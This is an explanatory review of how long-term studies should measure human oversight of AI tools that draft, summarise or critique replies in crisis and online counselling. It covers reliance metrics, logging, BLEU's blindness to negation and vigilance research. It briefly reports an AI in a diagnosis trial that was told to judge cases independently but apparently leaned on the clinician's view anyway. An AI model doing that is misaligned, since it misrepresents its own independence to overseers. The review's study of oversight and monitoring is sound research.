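# Human oversight of AI-assisted counselling: what long-term studies in live services need to measure

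## How AI tools assist counsellors, and what a study has to trace

In AI-assisted counselling, a counsellor talks with a help-seeker while software reads the conversation and offers the counsellor material to use. The software may draft a reply, find a similar past case, summarise a long correspondence or comment on a message before it is sent. The counsellor, who may be a crisis-line volunteer, peer supporter, professional counsellor or therapist, decides what the help-seeker receives. Many of the newer tools run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these tools from chatbots that counsel people directly and from simulated clients on which trainees practise, which use the same technology.

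Counselling services turn to AI tools because demand for support is growing faster than their staff. It is harder to establish whether the tools help or harm the people who write in.

### Settings and tools

Crisis lines respond immediately to people in acute distress by phone, text or chat, usually free of charge and often around the clock. *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* (Crawford, Earle and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a review of the field, notes that responders range from university students to trained therapists, some paid and some volunteers. Email counselling is slower, which gives the counsellor time to study the help-seeker's letter before answering. On peer support platforms such as TalkLife, people with little or no training reply to each other's posts. In psychotherapy, AI has so far been used mostly for tasks outside the session. *General-Purpose Artificial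 Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* cites a survey in which 43% of Australian mental health professionals had used AI in the previous six months, chiefly for research and for writing reports or letters.

AI tools help counsellors most directly by drafting complete replies. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied a copilot that does this on a WhatsApp crisis line in India. Counsellors can request a draft, then send, edit or discard it.

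Other tools retrieve examples. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline 113 tested a program that searches earlier, well-rated chats for moments similar to the current one and shows what the counsellor wrote then. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues report the trial in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*. Before building the program, Salmi asked 113 staff whether they would prefer tailored AI advice of unknown origin or a less specific example from a real conversation. Most chose the real conversation, according to *How AI can improve 113 Suicide Prevention's counselling services*, an article from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science.

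Summaries and hypotheses suit longer cases. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of CAIA, a German system for email counselling that summarises the correspondence, proposes hypotheses about the relationships in it and suggests methods for the next reply. Tech Matters, which develops the helpline software Aselo, describes a simpler feature in *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry*. One click produces an editable three-paragraph summary of a chat for the counsellor's records.

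HAILEY suggests changes to what the counsellor has already written. In an example from *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a peer supporter types "Don't worry!" and HAILEY advises replacing it with "It must be a real struggle!"

These designs differ in when the suggestion arrives. A full draft can appear before the counsellor has formed any view of the message, whereas feedback comes after the counsellor has drafted a reply. A summary influences replies indirectly, and a wrong detail in it can affect every reply that follows.

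### From one suggestion to an outcome

Suppose a student writes to a crisis text line at one in the morning. She has failed an exam for the second time, can't face telling her parents, and says she is tired of everything. The counsellor has two other chats open and asks the AI copilot for a draft reply. The draft contains a sympathetic message and a question about whether she has thought about a study plan for the resit. He keeps the sympathetic message but replaces the question with two others: what she means by being tired of everything, and whether she is thinking about suicide. A few minutes later she answers that she sometimes does, though not tonight, and that nobody has asked her before. They talk for another forty minutes and agree on who she will call in the morning.

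A study of this copilot has five links to trace:

- **Suggestion.** The study needs the wording of the draft, the moment it appeared, and a competent judgement on whether it suited the case. This one passed over the most important sentence in the student's message.
- **Decision.** What matters is the difference between the reply the counsellor sent and the reply he would have written with no draft on the screen. Nobody can observe the second. Perhaps he would have asked about suicide sooner. Perhaps he would have missed the remark, and the poor draft made him look again.
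- **Conversation.** The student might have disclosed more, changed the subject or left the chat.
- **Outcome.** This is how she fares: her distress when the chat ends, whether she makes the call, whether she is safe in the weeks after.
- **Change over months.** The counsellor may come to read the drafts less closely, may learn from them, or may lose some of his unaided skill. Meanwhile the developer may replace the model underneath.

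The first four links closely resemble the "information value chain" that Coiera (2019) describes for clinical software in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure*. In that chain, a user interacts with a system, receives information, changes a decision and alters the care, which may change the patient's outcome. Coiera warns against assuming that a good result at one step carries over to the next.

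In one of Coiera's worked examples, a feedback tool gave cardiac rehabilitation teams 1,000 readings on the quality of their care. Of these, 614 pointed to a problem. The teams chose 379 to act on, followed through on 31, and changed no patient outcome. Only about 3% of the readings led to any change in care. An evaluator who measured only the teams' decisions would have seen them choose to act on 62% of the problems and called the tool a success. Coiera places the failure between decision and action, where the teams may have needed more resources and leadership, and concludes that a better tool would not have changed the result.

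Events later in the chain are also rarer and more serious. A busy helpline can log thousands of suggestions in a week, but the outcomes that matter most, such as suicide attempts, are few, and the helpline usually doesn't learn of them. A study with enough data to assess counsellors' edits may therefore have far too little to assess safety.

A tool can be worth having without improving outcomes. Coiera gives the example of a video consultation that spares patients the journey to a clinic. If the usual care was already good, it is enough that patients do no worse by video. A service that buys a copilot to save its counsellors' time could make the same argument, but it would still have to measure help-seekers' outcomes to know that they were no worse.

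### In the loop and on the loop

The counsellor approved everything before it reached the student, so this was a human-in-the-loop arrangement. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI answers by itself while people monitor it and review selected cases. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats this as supervisory control. Its main appeal is scale.

Grow Therapy, a US company, has an AI coach that talks with therapy clients between their sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coach was overseen across 352,649 conversations. One language model writes the coach's replies, and a second checks each client message for signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or partner violence. If it detects a serious concern, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis contacts and alerts the client's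 therapist. Another model scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians read a subset weighted towards safety events, low scores and unusual length, plus a random sample for calibration. They confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. They also found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company reset the system's thresholds.

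Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians approve every output would be less safe, because even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. This argument is persuasive for a clinician who skims hundreds of finished AI messages, but it applies less clearly to a counsellor who is in the conversation and has to write the next line anyway. Their deployment did not test the claim, since it had no arm in which clinicians approved each reply. Three of the five authors work for the company, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

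The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. It counts oversight as effective only if the human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that standard, a service using either arrangement has to show that human involvement improves outcomes, and the approval button alone is not enough evidence.

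### What counts as an effect

In 61.9% of the coaching conversations at Grow Therapy, the scoring model rated clients' language as more positive or hopeful by the end. Some of those clients would have felt better after an hour with a friend, or with no conversation at all, so this figure does not measure a causal effect, which is the difference between what happens with the tool and what would have happened to the same people without it. In *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) write the average effect as E(Y<sup>a=1</sup> − Y<sup>a=0</sup>), where Y is the outcome, a = 1 means the person had the exposure (here, a counsellor with the tool), a = 0 means they did not, and E is the average over everyone.

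No one can observe both values for the same person, because the student had only one conversation that night, with the draft on the screen. Researchers therefore substitute results from a comparison group of people whose counsellors had no tool. This works only if the two groups would have had the same average outcomes under the same conditions.

Confounding is the distortion that appears when they would not, because something affects both the use of the tool and the outcome. The difficulty of the case is the obvious candidate. Take 200 invented conversations, half of them easy and half hard, and a tool that has no effect whatever. Help-seekers feel better after 80% of the easy conversations and 40% of the hard ones, and counsellors mostly open the tool when they are struggling:

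| Conversations | Felt better, tool opened | Felt better, tool not opened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| Hard | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| All | 48 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

In the bottom row, a useless tool looks harmful by 24 percentage points. Comparing easy conversations with easy ones and hard with hard removes this error, but only if the service recorded how hard each conversation was, and much of what makes a conversation hard is never recorded. A similar pattern appeared at the Dutch helpline, where chats in which counsellors opened the tool lasted 66 minutes on average, against 52 for the rest. Counsellors may have turned to the tool in harder chats, or the tool may have prolonged the chats, and the two averages are consistent with either explanation.

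Randomisation accounts for causes that nobody recorded. If a coin toss decides which conversations have the tool available, both groups will have about the same mix of easy and hard cases, and of anything else that might affect the outcome. In the invented example, about 60% of help-seekers in each group would feel better, and the comparison would correctly show no effect.

Even after random assignment, the analyst can bias the comparison by dropping the many conversations in which counsellors left the tool closed. With the same habits as before, counsellors who have the tool would open it in 10 of 50 easy conversations and 40 of 50 hard ones. Of the 50 help-seekers whose counsellors opened it, 24 would feel better. That is 48%, against 60% in the comparison group, so the tool would again falsely appear to do harm. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this error by comparing the groups as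 they were randomly assigned, whether or not anyone opened the tool. It measures what happens if counsellors get the tool, which is what a service manager wants to know, though it will be small if few of them use it.

### What field studies have measured so far

Most published studies of counsellor-facing tools stop well short of the outcome.

| Study | Tool | Who was seeking help | Main things measured |
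|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Indian copilot | Real help-seekers | Counsellors' opinions and edits |
| Steigerwald and colleagues | CAIA | Trained students playing a part | Panels opened, counsellors' comments |
| Salmi and colleagues | 113's retrieved examples | Real help-seekers | Counsellors' confidence after a shift, use of the tool |
| Sharma and colleagues | HAILEY | Nobody live; existing posts | Empathy expressed in the written replies |
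| Tech Matters | Aselo summaries | Real help-seekers | Accuracy ratings, edits, time spent on records |

Another tool, CARE, gives volunteer peer counsellors suggested responses. In the user study in *Helping the Helper* (2023), a researcher played the person seeking support.

There are decent reasons to collect data from counsellors and to test tools with actors rather than help-seekers. Software records clicks and edits easily, and counsellors are available to fill in surveys. Help-seekers may be anonymous, in distress and unreachable once the chat closes, and an untested tool is safer with an actor than with someone in danger. But a counsellor's approval is weak evidence of how a tool affects the help-seeker. At Aselo's pilot helplines, counsellors rated about 60% of the summaries and called 81% of those very accurate. The tool had shortened these counsellors' paperwork, and the other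 40% of summaries went unrated. Wider research on clinicians has the same weakness. Many of the studies in the scoping review *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health* rely on self-reported attitudes.

Pham and colleagues say that acceptance is necessary but not sufficient evidence of better care, and that they measured no client outcomes. They cite earlier work at the same helpline that found counselling quality was better on 23 measures with the copilot. Those measures cover the conversation but do not show what happened to clients afterwards.

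It is unclear how much other evidence exists. Crawford and colleagues know of no earlier review devoted to AI in real-time crisis support. In August 2026 they published the protocol for a scoping review, which will map the research without pooling the results into a single estimate. Their search of seven databases returned 4,685 records, or 3,380 without duplicates. Far fewer will be relevant, because these are only matches for search terms. For each eligible study, the reviewers will record whether the AI acts alone or with a human in the loop, and whether the tool is in development, on trial or in routine use. They expect results by winter 2027. They anticipate that studies will describe the accuracy of the models better than long-term implementation, and they name effects on user outcomes among the likely priorities for new research. The review will leave out email counselling, because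 the protocol covers only services that respond in real time.

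## How suggestions change what counsellors write and decide

The counsellor's decision is the easiest step for software to record, because the draft and the reply box are on the same screen. The record is also easy to misread, since a service may find that its counsellors send most drafts unchanged and still not know whether the drafts affected any conversations.

### What to record for each suggestion

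Six events need separate entries in the log:

| Event | What it means | Why it needs its own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | The tool had a suggestion ready | Without it, suggestions that counsellors ignored drop out of the count |
| Requested | The counsellor asked for a suggestion | Counsellors who ask are often stuck, so these moments differ from the rest |
| Seen | The suggestion was on the screen long enough to read | A suggestion in a closed panel cannot have influenced anyone |
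| Sent unchanged | The reply matches the draft word for word | This is the only form of acceptance that needs no judgement about similarity |
| Edited | The counsellor sent an altered version | The log must keep both texts |
| Rejected | The counsellor saw the draft and wrote something else | The discarded draft may still have shaped the reply |

Each entry needs a timestamp, as do the help-seeker's message and the counsellor's first keystroke. A counsellor who sends a fifty-word draft three seconds after it appears has hardly read it. One who started typing before the draft appeared already had a reply in mind. Researchers can also use the timestamps to find cases where counsellors used the tool at the wrong moment, which was a problem in the Dutch trial.

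The log has to include what happens to the text of each draft as well as which buttons counsellors click. Pham and colleagues interviewed 20 counsellors in India, and 12 described copying drafts out of the tool and pasting them. Software that tracked only an "accept" button could count those drafts as rejected.

### How BLEU measures an edit, and what it misses

To measure how much counsellors change a draft, researchers can use BLEU, a score of the overlap between two texts. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe it as a way to grade machine translations against human ones. A program works out what share of the words in one text also occur in the other, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the first text is shorter than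 the second:

BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Identical texts score 1. Texts with no run of four words in common score 0.

Suppose the copilot drafts "You do not have to face this alone tonight" and the counsellor accidentally deletes "not". All eight remaining words occur in the draft, as do six of the seven two-word runs, four of the six three-word runs and three of the five four-word runs. The geometric mean of these proportions is 0.77, and multiplying it by the 0.88 penalty for the missing word gives an overlap score of 0.68. If the sentence were in the middle of a 41-word draft, the same deletion would give a score of 0.94, even though it reverses the sentence's meaning. A counsellor who instead wrote "Nobody expects you to get through tonight by yourself" would keep the meaning but score 0.

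Translation researchers know this weakness well. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) lists both faults, high scores for opposite meanings and low scores for paraphrases. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) compared three automatic scores with human ratings of translations and found BLEU the least suitable for sentences containing a negation. Newer scores still have the problem. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports that METEOR, which also matches synonyms, gave 0.91 to a translated tweet that had lost its "not" and 0.99 to the correct version. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) found that scores built on language models are also insensitive to negation, and trained a version that handles it better.

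BLEU is still useful for sorting thousands of edits by size. To find dangerous edits, a service would have to check separately for changes to negations, times, names, phone numbers and questions about suicide, even when the BLEU score is high.

### Edits on an Indian crisis line

Pham and colleagues' study of a WhatsApp crisis line provides the most detailed evidence on edits. The line introduced its copilot on 8 March 2025 and eventually gave it to more than 200 counsellors, both volunteers and staff. The researchers collected the 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent while using the copilot in its first seven months. They set aside 70.5% and analysed the remaining 27,778, which counsellors had edited substantially.

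The 70.5% includes both messages for which the counsellor had rejected the draft and messages with a BLEU score above 0.9. The researchers removed these two groups together and do not report the size of either, so the rate of unedited acceptance is unknown. They chose the 0.9 cut-off after inspecting pairs by hand and finding that those above it typically differed only in punctuation or minor wording. That inspection could miss rare edits that change the meaning, such as the loss of a "not".

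A language model, GPT-4.1, sorted the edits into types, and the researchers reviewed a random sample of its labels. One message could have several:

| What the counsellor did | Share of edited messages |
|---|---|
| Removed a question | 55.0% |
| Removed an expression of empathy | 33.5% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% |
| Added an expression of empathy | 7.5% |
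| Made another kind of edit | 3.6% |
| Made the message less specific | 0.1% |

These percentages imply a total of about 27,020 messages, not 27,778. The first figure would be 53.5% if the total were 27,778. The paper does not explain the gap, which is too small to change the ranking.

The edits were often extensive, with average BLEU scores of about 0.5 for most types. Some counsellors whom the researchers watched at work removed or softened early questions to build rapport and let the client lead, but others valued the questions. One draft offered general sympathy to a woman without support. The counsellor replaced it with a reference to the friends who had opposed her new relationship.

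None of the categories concerns risk. The counsellor in the earlier example, who replaced a question about a study plan with one about suicide, would be counted as having "changed a question", as would a colleague who only reworded it. The totals may also reflect the habits of a few people. Among the 28 counsellors interviewed or observed, some had requested fewer than 100 drafts by March 2026 and others more than 10,000. An average that gives each counsellor equal weight would show whether the typical counsellor edits drafts the way the totals suggest.

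Of the 69 counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, 56 answered a survey in April and May 2025. All but one rated it helpful or extremely helpful, 89.3% were likely to continue using it, 80.4% said it made them more efficient and 78.6% said it reduced their stress. Only 53.6% agreed that it fitted their approach to counselling. Only 45% of counsellors with less than six months' experience agreed that it helped them keep clients physically safe, compared with six of the seven with more than three years. In open answers, 19.6% said it helped most in cases of suicide and self-injury, while 14.3% said it helped least in these cases.

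Ninety per cent of the 20 interviewees raised worries about authenticity and 55% feared losing their skills, whereas few survey respondents mentioned either unprompted. The interviews included people who had never used the copilot or had stopped using it, and an hour's conversation brings out worries that a tick-box form does not. However, the coding was generous, because a theme counted for an interviewee if any one of three coders had applied it. The helpline's leaders helped recruit for both the survey and the interviews, which may have made some counsellors less openly critical.

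Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one text service in one country, that survey respondents may differ from non-respondents, and that self-reports may not match performance. They collected data at one point in time, so they could not track skill or burnout, and they did not compare the service with AI-only counselling. They also had no replies written without the copilot to compare with the edited ones, which is a more serious gap for judging how suggestions influence counsellors.

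### What an opened panel shows

Steigerwald and colleagues measured counsellors' attention to CAIA, the German email system, because it drafts no replies to compare with what counsellors sent. In their four-week field test, 34 counsellors corresponded with 13 trained students who played clients from prepared case descriptions. Twenty-three of the counsellors were experienced, and 11 had just finished a course in online counselling. The 36 correspondences contained 321 messages, for which CAIA produced 1,257 outputs. Each of its panels stayed closed beside the correspondence until the counsellor clicked on it.

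The researchers tracked 31 of the counsellors and logged 1,128 panel openings, including two ordinary tools for notes and highlighting. Counsellors opened suggested methods most often (190 times), followed by hypotheses about the client's relationships (178). They had a panel open in 53% of typing sessions, and one of these two open in about a quarter.

An open panel is better evidence than a survey answer, because it shows that the material was on the screen while the counsellor was writing. But the counsellor may not have read it, or may have read it and disagreed. Counsellors opened the hypotheses panel second most often, yet seven of the ten comments on it were negative. They opened the map of the client's social network about as often as their own notes, although it received 14 negative comments and only one positive. They complained that the map assigned roles wrongly and duplicated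 institutions. Counsellors may have opened some panels only because the researchers had asked them to explore the tools and write down feedback. They also tended to go through the panels in the order they appeared on the screen.

Steigerwald and colleagues say they examined acceptance, not effectiveness. They add that four weeks on an unfamiliar platform may be too short for stable habits to form, and that students may write differently from real clients. Using students would, however, let a follow-up study give the same opening letter to several counsellors, some using CAIA and some not, and have independent readers compare the replies.

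### Why acceptance is not influence

How much a counsellor edits a draft does not reliably show how much the draft influenced them. A counsellor who sends a draft unchanged may have been about to write much the same thing. Another may rewrite every word and still follow the draft's plan, asking about coping strategies because the draft did.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that people who agree with an AI may be relying on it or may simply share its opinion. Researchers cannot tell which by asking people what they thought of the advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

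Researchers can estimate what a counsellor would have done without a suggestion by asking for the counsellor's judgement before showing the suggestion, or by withholding some suggestions at random.

### Comparing judgements before and after

Over-reliance is following a suggestion that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. The simplest rates are:

- over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions followed ÷ all wrong suggestions seen
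- under-reliance rate = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions seen

A study needs both. A counsellor who sends everything has no under-reliance at all, and one who ignores the tool has no over-reliance.

These rates still combine cases where the suggestion changed the counsellor's decision with cases where the counsellor had already made the same mistake. For example, a tool might wrongly suggest in 100 chats that there is no need to ask about suicide. Before seeing the suggestion, counsellors intend to ask in 80 chats and not to ask in 20. After seeing it, they drop the question in 12 of the 80 and still leave it out in 18 of the 20. The over-reliance rate is 30%, but counsellors abandoned a correct judgement in only 12 chats, or 15% of the 80 where they had intended to ask. In the other 18, they had already made the same mistake as the tool, though seeing the suggestion may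 have kept some of them from reconsidering.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two measures that use the person's first judgement. Relative self-reliance is how often people stayed right when their first judgement was right and the advice was wrong, here 68 of 80 cases, or 85%. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right.

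In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave student teachers classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of them deliberately misleading. Among those who recorded a judgement first, 25.8% of final answers fully reproduced the misleading advice, but only 10.3% had changed from right to wrong. So in at least three-fifths of the apparent copying, the student was already wrong before seeing the advice, although some may have swapped one wrong answer for another.

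In counselling, someone also has to decide which suggestions are wrong. Yan had seven experts agree on the best answer to each scenario, and a helpline could ask experienced supervisors to judge suggestions without knowing what the counsellor sent. They would have to judge each part of a draft separately. The counsellor who kept the copilot's sympathetic wording and discarded its study-plan question was right both times, and a single verdict on the whole draft would hide this. Research offers little guidance on this. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and such measures have mostly been used for tasks with one correct answer, where people accept or reject the AI's suggestion. The reviewers say measures suited to generative AI, whose outputs often have no single correct answer, are highly underexplored.

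### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, a study can measure partial influence. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first judgement and the suggestion that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose a counsellor rates a help-seeker's suicide risk at 4 out of 10, the tool then suggests 8, and the counsellor settles on 5. The weight given to the suggestion is (5 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4) = 0.25, because the counsellor moved a quarter of the way towards it. A weight of 0 means the suggestion changed nothing, 1 means the counsellor adopted it, and a negative value means the counsellor moved away from it.

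People who receive advice usually keep more of their own view than they give up. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets, found that people moved on average 32% of the way towards advice from advisers described as low in quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards good ones. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative care professionals to estimate whether patients would survive two weeks. They moved on average 44% of the way towards advice they believed came from an algorithm and 31% towards identical advice they believed came from another clinician. In a forecasting task in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), however, a human expert had more influence, with a shift of 44% compared with 38% and 41% for two AI advisers.

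The measure is undefined when the counsellor's first judgement equals the advice. Bruun and colleagues excluded those cases, so the measure cannot register the effect of a suggestion that confirms what the counsellor already thought. It is also unstable when the first judgement and the advice are close. A counsellor who goes from 7 to 9 after a suggestion of 8 has a weight of 2, which researchers usually cut to 1. Averages can mislead too. If half the counsellors ignore the tool and half adopt its suggestions completely, the mean weight is 0.5, although no counsellor compromised between their own judgement and the advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* attributes this point to earlier work on advice.

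More importantly, the weight does not show whether the counsellor was right to change their rating. A weight of 0.25 is under-reliance if supervisors put the risk at 8, but a slight shift towards a false alarm if they put it at 4. The formula also does not apply to prose, so a study of a copilot that drafts replies would have to ask for a rating of risk or urgency alongside the reply.

Counsellors' confidence is worth recording at the same time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, in which people were less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they were more confident in their own first answer. Without a confidence rating, researchers comparing two tools could mistake a difference in counsellors' confidence for a difference between the tools.

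### How asking first changes the work

Recording a judgement makes people think before they see the suggestion and gives them a position to defend. Yan's experiment randomly assigned student teachers either to record their own judgement first or to see the recommendation first. Those who saw the recommendation first reproduced misleading advice completely in 46.8% of their answers, compared with 25.8% for those who judged first. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well.

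*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar reaction among 19 veterinary radiologists. Some saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray, and others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. Those who went first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional findings, or about 5% of those the AI disagreed with. This helped them avoid some of the AI's errors, but they also missed some of its corrections, and the AI was more accurate than they were. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step added no time on average. That may not hold in counselling, where a distressed person is waiting for an answer.

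If researchers ask counsellors for a first judgement before showing every suggestion, they are evaluating a different tool from the one counsellors normally use, and they will probably underestimate over-reliance. A service could reduce this bias by asking before only a small random share of suggestions and making the question answerable in one tap, such as a risk rating or a choice between exploring, comforting and planning. Comparing the final replies with those written when the service did not ask would measure the effect of the question itself.

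The tool should not receive the counsellor's answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, an AI was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's assessment, but transcripts suggested that it relied on that assessment anyway. If a counselling tool did the same, its agreement with the counsellor would be little evidence that either was right.

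### Withholding some suggestions at random

The other approach requires no extra work from counsellors. The software randomly selects perhaps one in ten of their requests for a draft, and for those it generates and stores the draft without showing it. Replies written with and without a visible draft then all come from moments when a counsellor wanted help, so the difficulty of the chat should not distort the comparison.

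Researchers can use the hidden drafts to measure how often a counsellor's reply matches a draft the counsellor never saw. Suppose independent readers find the same main content in the draft and the reply in 75% of cases when the counsellor saw the draft, and in 30% when the counsellor did not. Seeing the draft then accounts for about 45 percentage points of the agreement. This is an average, so it doesn't show which replies the tool changed.

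A lottery that withholds some drafts also measures only the effect of one more draft. A counsellor who has read five drafts in the same chat may already have adopted their tone and direction, so they may still influence the sixth reply even if the sixth draft is hidden. A counsellor who asks for a draft and gets none may be irritated or lose time, which also affects the reply. Warnings about immediate danger should be exempt from the lottery.

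### Influence that leaves no edit

Some of the most important effects of suggestions are on how counsellors understand a case. One of the Indian counsellors said that the copilot had picked up the absence of a client's husband, which changed the counsellor's whole perspective on the case. If that counsellor had discarded the draft and written every later message alone, the log would show a rejection even though the suggestion had redirected the conversation.

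Harm can be equally invisible. Counsellors at the same helpline complained that the copilot moved to coping mechanisms too soon and left clients too little room to open up. If a counsellor follows its suggestions, a client may never mention the problem that made her write, and the counsellor's edits won't show that it was missed.

A fluent draft may also discourage a counsellor from admitting uncertainty. In an experiment with 831 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice lowered the rate at which participants suspended judgement by about 16 percentage points and lowered their accuracy by about 18 points. The task was not counselling, but uncertainty is useful to counsellors because it prompts them to ask questions. A counsellor who does not know what a student means by "tired of everything" will ask her, but if he has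 just read a plausible draft about exam stress, he may think he already knows and not ask.

To find topics that counsellors leave out because of the copilot's suggestions, a study has to examine whole conversations. Before reading any, supervisors could list what a competent counsellor would explore in each kind of case, such as suicidal thoughts, access to means, who else is at home and what happened that day. Reviewers who don't know whether the copilot was available would then mark which topics came up, when, and who raised them. The service would have to randomise access to the copilot by conversation or by counsellor rather than by message, because a topic left out of an early draft may stay out of the chat long after the drafts have stopped.

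## Whether counsellors catch the tool's mistakes

A copilot that drafts thousands of replies will sometimes draft a harmful one, and a human-in-the-loop service relies on the counsellor to stop it. Researchers can measure how reliably counsellors catch such mistakes, much as they would assess a medical screening test, by counting both the mistakes they catch and the ones they miss.

### Review as a detection task

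Suppose a counsellor reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 10 contain a serious mistake:

| | Counsellor rejects or repairs it | Counsellor sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft with a serious mistake | 6 (hits) | 4 (misses) |
| Sound draft | 30 (false alarms) | 960 (correct acceptances) |

The counsellor's sensitivity is the share of mistakes caught, hits ÷ (hits + misses), which here is 60%. The other 40%, the share missed, is the over-reliance rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that the counsellor rejected, 30 of 990 or 3%. Overall accuracy is not very informative when mistakes are rare. This counsellor handled 96.6% of the drafts correctly, but one who sent every draft unread would score 99%.

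Counsellors also rewrite sound drafts to suit their own style, as many did on the Indian crisis line. A study should therefore count a rewrite of a sound draft as a false alarm only if the counsellor says that something in the draft was wrong.

A counsellor with low sensitivity may be unable to recognise a bad draft, or may recognise it and hesitate to reject it. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures the ability to tell bad drafts from sound ones as

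d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For this counsellor, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.88) = 2.13. A colleague who catches 80% of the mistakes but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound drafts has almost the same score, 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. The colleague is no better at recognising a bad draft, only more willing to reject one. Training in what bad drafts look like might help both of them, while a quicker way to discard a draft would mostly help the first.

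### Why people miss rare mistakes

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why operators on long watches missed signals. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research that followed, Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Reminding counsellors to read drafts carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

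People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment described in the review, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disk. These rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total. When they were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. Over the session, people became more reluctant to report a target, but their sensitivity (d′) did not fall. Later researchers found that d′ often falls too, especially when items arrive quickly. The review questions some of that evidence, partly because people may have stopped looking at the screen.

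Some kinds of mistake are much rarer than others, and people seem to adjust separately to how often each kind appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

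If those rates held for drafts, which nobody has shown, improving a copilot could let more mistakes through. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 drafts give a wrong emergency number and counsellors catch 92% of them, so 0.8 get through. If the developer then reduces the mistake to 1.5 drafts per 1,000, and counsellors come to expect it less and catch only 27%, 1.1 get through.

Counselling is less monotonous than watching a dial because the help-seeker keeps replying, and a counsellor may notice a bad draft because it clashes with what they were about to say. These differences probably help counsellors catch mistakes most early in a shift, with one conversation open, and less at four in the morning, with three chats open and after 200 good drafts in a row.

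### Bad advice and missing warnings

A counsellor who acts on bad advice from the tool makes an error of commission, for example by sending a draft that promises a suicidal man complete secrecy when the helpline would have to call an ambulance. In an error of omission, the counsellor overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it. The counsellor in the earlier example would have made one if he had accepted the study-plan question and never asked what the student meant by being "tired of everything". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that non-AI automation led people into both kinds of error in fields such as aviation.

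Errors of commission and errors of omission need separate counts because they have different denominators. The denominator for errors of commission is the number of wrong suggestions that counsellors saw, all of which are in the tool's log. The denominator for errors of omission is the number of moments when the tool should have raised something and did not. The log doesn't record those moments, so somebody has to find them by reading conversations.

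Omissions are also harder for the counsellor to catch. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, points out that a reader has to know what is missing to notice an omission, because there is no wrong sentence on the page to correct. A study that plants only visibly wrong sentences in drafts will therefore overestimate how well counsellors catch errors.

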